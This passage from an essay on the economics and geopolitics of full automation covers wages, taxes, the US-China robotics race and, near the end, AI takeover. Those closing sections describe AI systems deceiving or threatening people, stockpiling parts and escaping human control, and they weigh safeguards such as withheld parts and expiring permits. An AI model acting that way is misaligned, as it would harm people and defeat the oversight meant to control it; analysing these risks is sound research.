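| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
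| Burst of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

After wages collapse in the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year, but the paper's parameters imply that wages stay about 64% below their starting level. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines do about 80% of tasks, then soon drop by about 85%.

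A recent successor, Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), reaches a less pessimistic conclusion about the level of wages. It assumes that AI can do all work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. A worker then earns at most the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Average wages are higher than before AGI, but they stop rising with output, so labour's share of income still approaches zero.

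Hanson and Restrepo disagree largely because they make different assumptions about machines. In Hanson's model, the cost of replacing a worker falls forever. In Restrepo's, the amount of computing needed to do a person's work eventually stops falling, and each unit of computing keeps its value. If engineers went on finding ways to do the same work with less computing, the limit on wages would keep falling too.

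In Trammell and Korinek's survey, the effect of automation on wages depends largely on whether machines are perfect substitutes for people. Wages stagnate or fall if they are, but rise if they are imperfect substitutes, because more machines then make human work more valuable, even as labour's share of income falls. In a model by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, land eventually becomes so scarce that its owners receive nearly all income, and wages fall towards zero.

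### When wages could still rise

Wages are most likely to rise during the investment boom, when companies need people to build factories, install machines and maintain early robots. In the table of ceilings, a boom that doubled robot prices and pushed interest rates to 50% would raise the wage ceiling for jobs robots can do from $6.30 to $17. Workers whose jobs robots still couldn't do would have no such ceiling.

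People could also gain for as long as weak links remain. Labour's share of American income fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), which estimates that further automation would raise average wages, though wages might fall in some sectors. That estimate applies to an economy that still needs workers. Jones and Tonetti show that if people always had to do a few essential tasks, labour's share could rise to 100%, because machines would make everything else abundant.

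The third possibility is that customers want a human. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples of "nostalgic jobs", which society may reserve for people. They find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing after full automation becomes possible. Human services could still be a small share of the economy. If output grew 20-fold and people spent 5% of their income on these services, that spending would equal the entire output of today's economy.

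Restrepo doubts that this preference for human workers would survive much better machines. An AI therapist could be available at any hour and draw on complete knowledge of the patient, and few parents would deny a sick child the best diagnosis just because a machine made it. The objection is strong for medicine but weaker for sport, live music and religious services, where the person is part of what the customer is paying for. Those jobs might support high average pay but go to a few stars, leaving most people with little.

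### Prices and the measurement of output

Physical goods would become more expensive at first, because the investment boom would drive up bids for machinery and builders. A company that expects a robot factory to repay its cost in little more than a year can outbid a family building a house or a shop replacing its refrigerators. Binder expects the pressure on prices to ease as the new factories start production.

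In a largely automated economy, manufactured goods would become cheap because machines would make both the goods and the machines that produce them. How much this helped workers would depend on how far costs other than labour fell. Suppose an appliance costs $100, of which $60 pays for labour at $30 an hour. If that labour becomes available at $6.30 an hour and other costs stay the same, the price falls to $52.60. Someone earning $6.30 an hour would have to work 8.3 hours to buy the appliance, compared with 3.3 hours at the old wage and price. If the other costs fell by the same proportion as wages, the price would be $21 and the appliance would again take 3.3 hours of work.

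Many of those other costs are for buildings and equipment, which robots could also make more cheaply. But robots can't make land or ore. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put natural resources at about 5% of global income today and expect that share to stay low for a long time, rising towards 100% only if solar panels and robot factories filled the world. Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic. When they give scarce resources a 10% share of income in their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years, even though people never run out of tasks.

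Not all land would become expensive. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of a typical American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Much of a house's value comes from the building or from being near other people, and an automated factory needs neither. Sites with power, minerals or a port would probably gain more value than suburban plots.

These price changes would make national output hard to measure. Suppose people spend $50 on manufactured goods and $50 on human services. Factories then make ten times as many goods, the price of goods falls 20-fold relative to services, and the amount of services stays the same. Output has grown 5.5-fold at the old prices but only 1.4-fold at the new ones. American statisticians take a geometric average of the two results, which here gives 2.8. Each figure correctly measures something different, but none shows how many factories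 or weapons a country could build. Binder therefore measures growth in physical output.

### What high returns would do to interest rates

An investor who can double their money in a robot factory in 14 months won't lend it to a homebuyer at 5%. Interest rates would have to rise until other borrowers offered similar returns, after allowing for risk. At 20% interest, the monthly payment on a 30-year mortgage of $300,000 would be about $5,000, compared with $1,800 at 6%. High rates would move resources from housing to factories without anyone planning it.

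People might also save less if they expected to be rich soon, which would push rates up further. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that fear of extinction would have the same effect, since it gives people less reason to save. But people might save more because wealth would determine their share of an automated economy. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households accept low returns on machinery for this reason, yet the interest rate on one-year loans rises from about 3% to 10–16%.

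Yields on safe government bonds might not rise with growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls almost to zero and the extra return from holding shares instead of safe assets increases from 6% to over 20%. Bond-market evidence so far doesn't show investors preparing for a boom. Long-term yields fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks, according to Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). The fall could mean investors expected less growth or less danger, but if the 2026 model is right, low yields are weak evidence of either.

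### Who would receive the income

Owners of machines would gain the most. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021), in *Uneven Growth*, argue that automation already increases inequality by raising income from capital. Until now, this effect has been limited because returns fell and wages rose when owners accumulated more machines than workers could use. Trammell and Patel argue that this limit would disappear once machines could run without workers.

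The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% own no shares, even indirectly. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. The highest national figure for income on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

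The result could be worse, because the poorer half of Americans have about half of their wealth in housing, which is of little use to a robot factory. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has also grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and small investors can rarely buy into these companies. Poor countries would lose their usual way of catching up, combining imported machinery with cheap labour.

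Governments would lose much of their revenue as labour's share of national income fell. If workers receive 60% of national income and pay 30% of it in tax, the government collects 18% of national income from them. If their share falls to 10%, the same tax rate yields 3%.

### Taxes on spending, capital and land

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend shifting first to taxes on consumption. A constant 25% sales tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth. People who live off their investments pay it too, and it doesn't discourage investment, because the rate is the same whether people spend now or later. But owners who reinvest nearly everything pay little for years, while their share of the economy's capital keeps growing.

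Trammell and Patel therefore favour a progressive tax on capital itself, which would spread ownership as well as income but slow growth. In Binder's combined estimate, the automated economy grows at a rate of 0.59 a year. A 4% yearly tax on capital, paid entirely out of investment, would reduce that to 0.55 and lengthen the doubling time from 14 to 15 months. After ten years, the economy would be a third smaller than without the tax. Korinek and Lockwood also suggest a tax of about 4%, but only for a later stage in which autonomous AI systems own capital and use it for purposes other than human consumption.

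Capital can also move abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, the first raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the second. If returns are 5%, the second country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade. If returns are 100%, this takes less than a year. Trammell and Patel therefore consider international coordination essential, but they admit it would be difficult because a tax haven could soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, found the parts of their argument hard to keep separate, including who actually pays such taxes.

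Taxing land doesn't drive it abroad or reduce its supply. But if land and other natural resources earn 5% of total income, a tax that took all of those earnings would raise only 5% of total income. Assessors would also have to separate the value of a field from the value of its irrigation system.

A tax on robots would protect wages most directly. Charging $5,000 a year for each robot in the worked example would raise the wage ceiling by $1.43 an hour, which wouldn't replace a lost $30 wage. It would also make goods more expensive and discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood would instead tax robot services that consumers buy, such as house cleaning, as long as human consumption remains a good tax base. A tax on factory robots could still give workers time to adjust early on.

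### Public stakes and cash payments

A government could also buy shares in AI and robot companies through a sovereign wealth fund, which invests on the public's behalf. The fund would earn little if AI disappointed and a lot if AI replaced most workers, which is when tax revenue from wages would collapse. Korinek and Lockwood also see the fund as a way to share the gains without discouraging investment. The government would have to buy before share prices reflected those gains, and officials would gain influence over the companies.

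A fund would have to be very large to replace wages. If it owned 5% of all capital and capital received 90% of income, it would earn 4.5% of national income. But if private owners reinvested nine-tenths of their returns, the fund would have to do the same to keep its 5% stake. It could then pay out only 0.45% of national income a year.

Giving shares directly to citizens, an idea known as universal basic capital, would leave less power with officials. But some people would sell their shares, and without wages they might never be able to buy them back. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people could spend their capital. Companies could also promise to share exceptional profits through windfall clauses, but these are voluntary, so perhaps only some companies would sign up.

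Equal cash payments would be the simplest way to support people who have neither a job nor investments. Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of national output. If output doubled, the same payments would cost a twentieth of it. Each payment would buy more and more manufactured goods, but perhaps less housing in crowded cities. Unlike shares, the payments would depend on each year's budget. People who no longer supplied labour or much tax revenue might have little power to stop a government from cutting the payments.

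## Military power, political power and human control

Binder notes that American military planners helped pay for the input-output tables behind the growth estimates because they wanted to know how fast industry could switch to making weapons. An automated industrial base could make that switch without hiring workers. It could also make most soldiers and taxpayers unnecessary, and eventually human technicians too.

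### Arms production without workers

Population has always limited how many weapons a country can make. The American aircraft industry employed about 2 million people at its peak in the Second World War, and no country of five million could have spared that many. Slightly more than a million of the half-speed robots in the earlier examples could do as much work. Binder also expects automated weapons to need fewer and fewer soldiers, so a small country could operate the weapons it made.

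A self-reproducing industrial base would still need energy, minerals and land. Binder thinks many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous one. Australia or Saudi Arabia would be better placed than Singapore, but each would first have to import the initial machines and parts, and the countries that make reducers, machine tools and chips might refuse to sell them.

If two countries grow in the same way and one starts L years earlier, it produces

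2^(L/d)

times as much as the other, where d is the doubling time in years. Binder's example is a two-year lead with yearly doubling, which gives 2², or four times the output. The table applies the formula to other doubling times from earlier estimates.

| Stage of growth | Doubling time | Value of a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling from today's economy | 4.3 years | 1.4 times the output |
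| Full speed on clean power, current methods | 20 months | 2.3 times |
| Binder's combined estimate | 14 months | 3.3 times |
| Binder's example | 12 months | 4 times |
| Full speed with leaner methods | 7 months | 11 times |

The fourfold advantage therefore applies only to economies that are already growing at full speed. In the first few years, when a rival would be deciding how to respond, the same lead is worth much less. The advantage is also fourfold only if both countries start with equally large industries. If the follower began with twice as much industry as the leader, the advantage would be only twofold. A follower that spent 20% of its output on arms could also match the arms spending of a leader four times its size that spent 5%.

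Higher industrial output also takes time to change an army. *Engines of Power*, a study of how electricity and similar technologies affected warfare, argues that such effects are broad but delayed, and favour militaries with a robust industrial base in the new technology. A country with four times the output would still have to design weapons that made use of it and learn how to use them.

### Whether rivals could copy, buy or steal the technology

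At a constant doubling time, the leader's advantage never grows beyond the original factor. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a more extreme case, in which larger economies grow faster because they can invest more in labour and technology. If an economy starts at size Y₀, its size after t years is

Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k sets the pace. Suppose one economy starts at size 2 and another at size 1. By the time the larger has grown tenfold to 20, the smaller has reached only 1.8, so the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 11. The formula reaches infinity at a finite date, so it can only describe a limited period.

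Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the other three-quarters could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

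The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that followers can copy the leader by hacking its computers, recruiting its engineers, or buying a robot and taking it apart. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell their services abroad, since most of the world's factories and manual workers are in other countries. For example, an American AI might direct German workers to build the first advanced robots in Germany. Forethought concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, which would mean blocking profitable sales by its own companies.

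A comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the online forum LessWrong argues that secrets would become easier to keep if AI systems replaced the staff, because no human employee would know anything worth stealing. Even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a large head start and the rest of the world neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo.

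That argument works better for software than for machinery. A company can keep a training method in its data centre, but it can't sell robots without letting buyers examine them. But a country that copies the designs still has to build the factories, so copying is more likely to stop it falling further behind than to let it catch up. If it copied every design on the day its rival reached four times its output, it would still have a quarter of the machines, and it would stay at a quarter unless it then grew faster than its rival.

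In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the idea that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to 30 years of technological advantage. Today's economies double roughly every 30 years, and much of that growth comes from better technology. An automated economy that doubled by building more of the same machines would have twice as many weapons, but they would be no more advanced. The comparison would hold only if the extra capacity also produced research at the old rate per unit of output.

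### First strikes and nuclear weapons

A country that expected to fall behind a rival might attack before that happened. In ordinary times, a country that grows three percentage points faster than another takes about 23 years to double its relative size. If one economy doubled every year and the other barely grew, the same shift would take about a year, leaving little time for diplomacy.

States have sometimes attacked a rival's nuclear programme and sometimes held back. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but American officials considered strikes on China's programme in the early 1960s and decided against them. An industrial base has thousands of sites, so it is harder to destroy than a reactor. Its weak points are the few plants that make something essential, such as advanced chips. Sabotage or an embargo aimed at those plants would be less dangerous than open war, and an attacker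 could deny responsibility for sabotage.

Nuclear weapons make open war between major powers much less attractive. A country that can deliver a few dozen warheads can destroy its enemy's largest cities, no matter how many drones the enemy has. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 warheads in early 2025.

Enough factories might eventually weaken that protection. If an attacker launches N warheads and the defender fires n interceptors at each, with a chance p that any one succeeds, the expected number that get through is

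N × (1 − p)^n

If 600 warheads are launched and each interceptor works half the time, firing four interceptors at each warhead would let about 38 warheads through. Firing ten at each would let through fewer than one on average, and an automated industry could plausibly build the 6,000 interceptors required. But this calculation assumes that interceptors fail independently. One design flaw or a good decoy could make them all miss, and no government could test the full system before relying on it. The other side could also build more warheads, or hide them from the leading country's growing number of sensors.

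Nuclear deterrence would therefore probably protect the major nuclear powers from invasion for at least the first few doublings. It would offer less protection to countries without nuclear weapons, or in disputes too small to justify using them.

### The United States and China

China makes nearly all the world's humanoids and installs most of its industrial robots, while the United States leads in AI chips and, by a smaller margin, in AI models.

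| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids shipped by leading makers, 2025 | A few hundred or fewer each | More than 5,000 each |
| Industrial robots installed in a year | About 34,000 (2024) | Over 350,000 (2025) |
| Usual time to build a robot plant | Two years or more | 10–12 months |
| Electricity used, 2025 | About 4.2 trillion kilowatt-hours | About 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours |
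| Best public AI model, December 2026 | In the lead | About three months behind |
| Computing capacity of the largest AI sites, November 2026 | 100 (SpaceX's Colossus 2) | 7 (Huawei's Horinger site) |

The humanoid figures come from Omdia, as reported in ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026), which compares AgiBot and Unitree with Tesla and Figure. Barclays put China's share of humanoid deployments at around 85% that year, and TechNode put Chinese makers' share of shipments above 97% in the first half of 2026. The robot installations come from the International Federation of Robotics, and the building times from Denain and Rivière. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimates the gap in AI models by comparing the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with the best closed models. The last row is an Epoch AI estimate,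 scaled so that the American site equals 100.

Neither China nor the United States can make all of its own precision parts. China dominates rare-earth magnets but buys many of its best grinding machines and machine-tool controllers from Europe and Japan. *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (Sun, 2026) reports that the United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion of machine tools it used in 2025. American makers would have to raise output by 63–83% to replace those imports. Makers of robot joints depend on precision grinders and on grinders for very small gears, but Sun could not confirm that any American company builds either in volume.

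A three-month lead in AI is worth little by itself. If output doubles every year, the lead amounts to 19% more output (2^0.25 ≈ 1.19), which is far less than China's present advantage in factories and electricity. The United States' lead in chips could matter much more, depending on how much computing each robot needs. On Binder's central estimate, China could probably find enough processors for a million robots. If each robot needed 100 times as much computing, China could have millions of robots it couldn't run, while the United States would have plenty of computing but few robots.

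### Robot policy on both sides

China has supported its robot makers directly. Its industry ministry published a plan for humanoids in 2023, with a goal of a secure supply chain by 2027. In 2025 the government announced a venture fund for robotics, AI and other advanced technologies, and expected it to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) over 20 years. Chinese planners also named embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) a priority for 2026–2030. In November 2025 they warned of a possible bubble, because more than 150 companies were making humanoids and many of their products were alike. Beijing can also limit exports of rare-earth magnets.

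American policy has so far concentrated on imports. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced advanced robots to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. Its stated reasons were that foreign suppliers could cut off deliveries and that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" the robots or use them to spy on Americans. Most electronic devices need FCC approval for sale in the United States, so the listing keeps new models off the market.

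Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, a law firm's guide to the rule, explains its limits:

- It covers networked robots that can move around and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms). Arms bolted to a factory floor are exempt.
- Models approved before 28 July may stay on sale, but even a minor change can require a new approval.
- A robot counts as domestic if its maker builds it in the United States and American components exceed 65% of the cost of all its components. That share rises to 75% in 2029.
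- The component test does not apply to off-the-shelf commercial products.
- The Department of War can exempt a foreign robot if, among other things, its maker commits to manufacturing in the United States.

The fourth point could matter a lot, because an American company might assemble a humanoid in California from mostly Chinese parts and still sell it if it qualified as an off-the-shelf product. The rule would then protect American assembly, the easiest part of the supply chain to expand, but do little for American gears and motors.

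The US government has started to address the rest of the supply chain. On 28 October, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026) ordered trade talks after an investigation found that imports threatened national security. The talks can last 180 days, until 26 April 2027, and tariffs may follow if they fail. *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States imports most of its factory robots. In Yam News's *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安 川普暫不課關稅尋求協商* (2026), Robert Little, a former robotics strategist at the parts maker Novanta, says he worries most about the domestic supply of sensors, actuators and precision gears.

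In January 2026 President Trump ordered negotiations over imports of processed critical minerals, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures America's Defense Supply Chains* (2026). The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the Pentagon has put Unitree on a list of companies that it says have ties to the Chinese military. China rejects that claim. The administration was also considering an executive order on robotics, according to Robotics 24/7's *Trump administration eyes national robotics strategy in effort to compete with China*.

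These measures could slow American robotics before they help it. Factories will lose access to new versions of the cheapest robots, and a tariff on precision grinders would raise costs for anyone making reducers in the United States. Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at Morningstar, told the Associated Press that the FCC's ban would protect American developers from price competition but would not slow China much, since it has a large domestic industry and other export markets.

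### Whether authoritarian states would build faster

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) suggests that authoritarian countries might have an advantage once AI progress depends on building factories. China and Saudi Arabia could expand quickly because they combine permissive rules with a strong industrial base. Authoritarian governments might also be able to keep savings higher than democracies can. Such a country could develop advanced AI late but still end up with the most industry.

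The saving rate makes a large difference to how fast an automated economy grows. Using Binder's combined growth rate of 0.59 a year, an economy that reinvests 80% of its net output grows at 0.47 a year, and one that reinvests 50% grows at 0.30. If they start at the same size, the first is nearly six times as large as the second after ten years.

But democracies can also invest heavily when they have a reason to. The United States devoted about 40% of its output to the Second World War at the peak. Its tank production grew much faster than the Soviet Union's, even though the Soviet Union was fighting off an invasion and started with more tank factories. High returns would also attract private money, whatever the government did.

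Governments that can act without consent also make large mistakes quickly. In 1958 China's leaders ordered a huge increase in steel output, and much of the metal people made in backyard furnaces was useless. An AI planner might avoid that kind of error, but only if officials told it the truth and the leader accepted its advice.

Davidson and colleagues also expect an industrial expansion to spread power more widely than a software race would, because it needs mines, factories and power stations, which many countries own. The argument that authoritarian states would have an advantage is strongest on permits and land, where democracies are visibly slow, and weaker on investment. Democracies could remove much of the disadvantage by approving industrial zones in advance, but this would mean overriding some of the local objections that slow them down.

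### Rulers who do not need their citizens

Binder argues that full automation would also change politics inside each country. Governments have always needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, and that need has given citizens some power over them. A ruler with automated factories and weapons would not need people for any of this. Binder writes that "full automation could make every state a petrostate", comparing such a ruler to one who lives off oil revenue and can ignore the population.

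Several accounts of history link democracy's success to states' need for their citizens. Industrial nations needed educated and empowered citizens to use new technology, which favoured democracies, according to the description of a podcast episode with Davidson, *how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025). *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* discusses a military version, in which democracies did well when the best weapons required many willing soldiers. The essay also notes that only about 10–20% of the residents of ancient Athens were citizens, and that democracies have dominated the world for only about a tenth of recorded history.

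The evidence from states rich in oil or minerals is mixed. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Botswana has held regular elections since independence while relying largely on diamonds for income.

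These counterexamples show that institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from taxpayers. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, pay income tax and serve in its army. Full automation would end this dependence too, so it would test institutions much harder than oil has.

Pensioners are in some ways a closer comparison. Most don't work or fight, and many receive more from the state than they pay in, yet democracies treat them generously because they vote. This is a good reason to think rights can outlast economic usefulness. But pensioners are a minority in a society that still needs most of its adults, and a government that stopped holding elections would have to deal with their working children.

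Soldiers provide another check, because they can refuse orders. The 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because troops would not attack the crowds in Moscow. Automated forces would obey whoever controlled them, unless their designers had built in limits. Forethought warns that a small group with obedient AI systems could seize a government and run it without civil servants' cooperation.

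Losing political power would not necessarily make people poor. Citizens of Kuwait and Qatar have little say over their rulers but receive generous benefits. In a rich enough automated economy, even a careless government could afford to support everyone, but citizens would have no reliable way to object if it stopped.

Owning the machines might not be enough to keep people in power. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who has argued that AI could gradually take power away from people, compares humans to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Taxes and public ownership could spread the income from machines, but the laws to secure them would be easiest to pass while governments still needed workers.

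### When machines no longer depend on people

So far, humans have owned and controlled the machines. In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain control of society against people's wishes. A closed industrial base mainly affects whether AI systems could succeed at this, rather than whether they would attempt it.

Today's AI systems depend on people for almost everything physical. People make the chips, run the power stations and replace failed parts in data centres. In the terms used for lunar factories, AI has very low closure, meaning that it can produce very little of what it needs to keep running. An AI that disabled human society would soon lose its electricity, and its remaining computers would gradually wear out.

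A self-replicating industrial base would remove that dependence on people, because its machines could repair themselves, generate their own power and make their own chips. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar, points out that many routes to takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth could allow a takeover sooner.

The risk would begin before the industrial base could reproduce itself without people. AI systems might pay, deceive or threaten people into doing the remaining work, and they would need only some people to cooperate. The systems could also stockpile parts. If people stopped supplying chips, the number of robots would stop growing, but robots that already had working chips might last for years.

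People would come to depend on the machines over time. If robots ran the farms, water systems and power stations, switching them off would endanger the people who gave the order. After ten years of automation, a shutdown could cause a famine, even if it would have been only a nuisance in the first year.

A takeover doesn't require full closure, because AI might gain control through hacking or political influence. People would still have a chance to recover if they ran the chip plants, but might not if they had handed over every essential job.

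### Safeguards on replication

Engineers were considering how to limit replicators long before robots could do factory work. The 1980 NASA team expected people to control its lunar factory remotely before it became autonomous. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, first drafted guidelines for tiny replicating machines in 1999. The guidelines propose sending the machines instructions from outside, making them depend on parts or fuel not found in nature, and setting dates on which they stop working. The same measures could apply to factories.

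In von Neumann's design, each machine carries its own copy of the instructions for building another. If a separate control centre instead sent the instructions one step at a time, the machines couldn't reproduce after the signal stopped. This would require a secure communication link, leave machines idle whenever the link failed, and expose them to jamming in a war. The safeguard also depends on who sends the instructions. Forethought describes replicators that take orders from AI systems, which would keep the replicators from reproducing out of control but wouldn't restrain the AI.

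People could instead approve each expansion. If all new capital had to wait three months for approval, Binder's growth rate at round-the-clock operation would fall from 0.79 to about 0.67 a year, by the formula for building delays, and the doubling time would rise from 10.5 to 12.4 months. After five years, a rival that skipped the wait would be over 80% larger, or about a quarter larger if the wait were one month. Quick approvals would therefore be easier to maintain, but officials would have less time to notice a problem and might end up relying on AI to check the plans.

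People could deliberately keep an industrial base's closure low by making some essential parts only elsewhere, so that withholding those parts would stop its robots. The best part to withhold would be hard to copy and quick to wear out. Chips are very hard to copy but can last for years. Strain-wave reducers wear out faster, so withholding them would stop robots sooner, but a capable industrial base could learn to make them. Whichever part people chose, factories would have to keep small stocks and accept stoppages when deliveries were late. The supplier could also demand high prices or political favours.

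Competition would erode this safeguard first, because countries already treat imported parts as a danger. The FCC's component rule, the American trade talks and China's plan for a secure supply chain are all meant to make each country less dependent on foreign suppliers. A country could become self-sufficient without its machines becoming so, since people could still run the domestic plants. But a government that feared a blockade would probably want essential parts made at home, and companies would want to automate the plants that made them.

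Operating permits that expire would limit how long a runaway system could last. If each robot needed its permit renewed every year to keep working, a million robots would need about 2,700 renewals a day. Software could process these easily, but someone who broke into it could renew every permit. Having people renew each permit in person would be safer but far more expensive. Armed forces would object most, because an enemy could disable an army by destroying the renewal office.

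Reserving some essential jobs for people would give the most direct control, but it would also reduce growth the most. Output could still grow about 20-fold if people kept one task in 20, but a country that automated the last task could keep growing beyond that. Companies would also face pressure to reduce the reserved jobs to a formality, such as pressing a button when prompted by a machine.

All of these safeguards give power to whoever controls the signal, the part or the permit. A single official with that authority could use it to seize power. To make that harder, several independent bodies would have to share the authority, which would slow decisions.

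Binder argues in general terms that competition makes restraint unstable, which is also a theme of Moorhouse's interview. The argument applies to each safeguard. An agreement between the main industrial powers could reduce the competitive pressure, and parts of it would be easier to check than limits on software, because satellites can detect new mines, power stations and factories. But inspectors would have to go inside a factory to check whether it waits for human approval before it builds another, and each government would have to let its rivals examine plants that could also make weapons.
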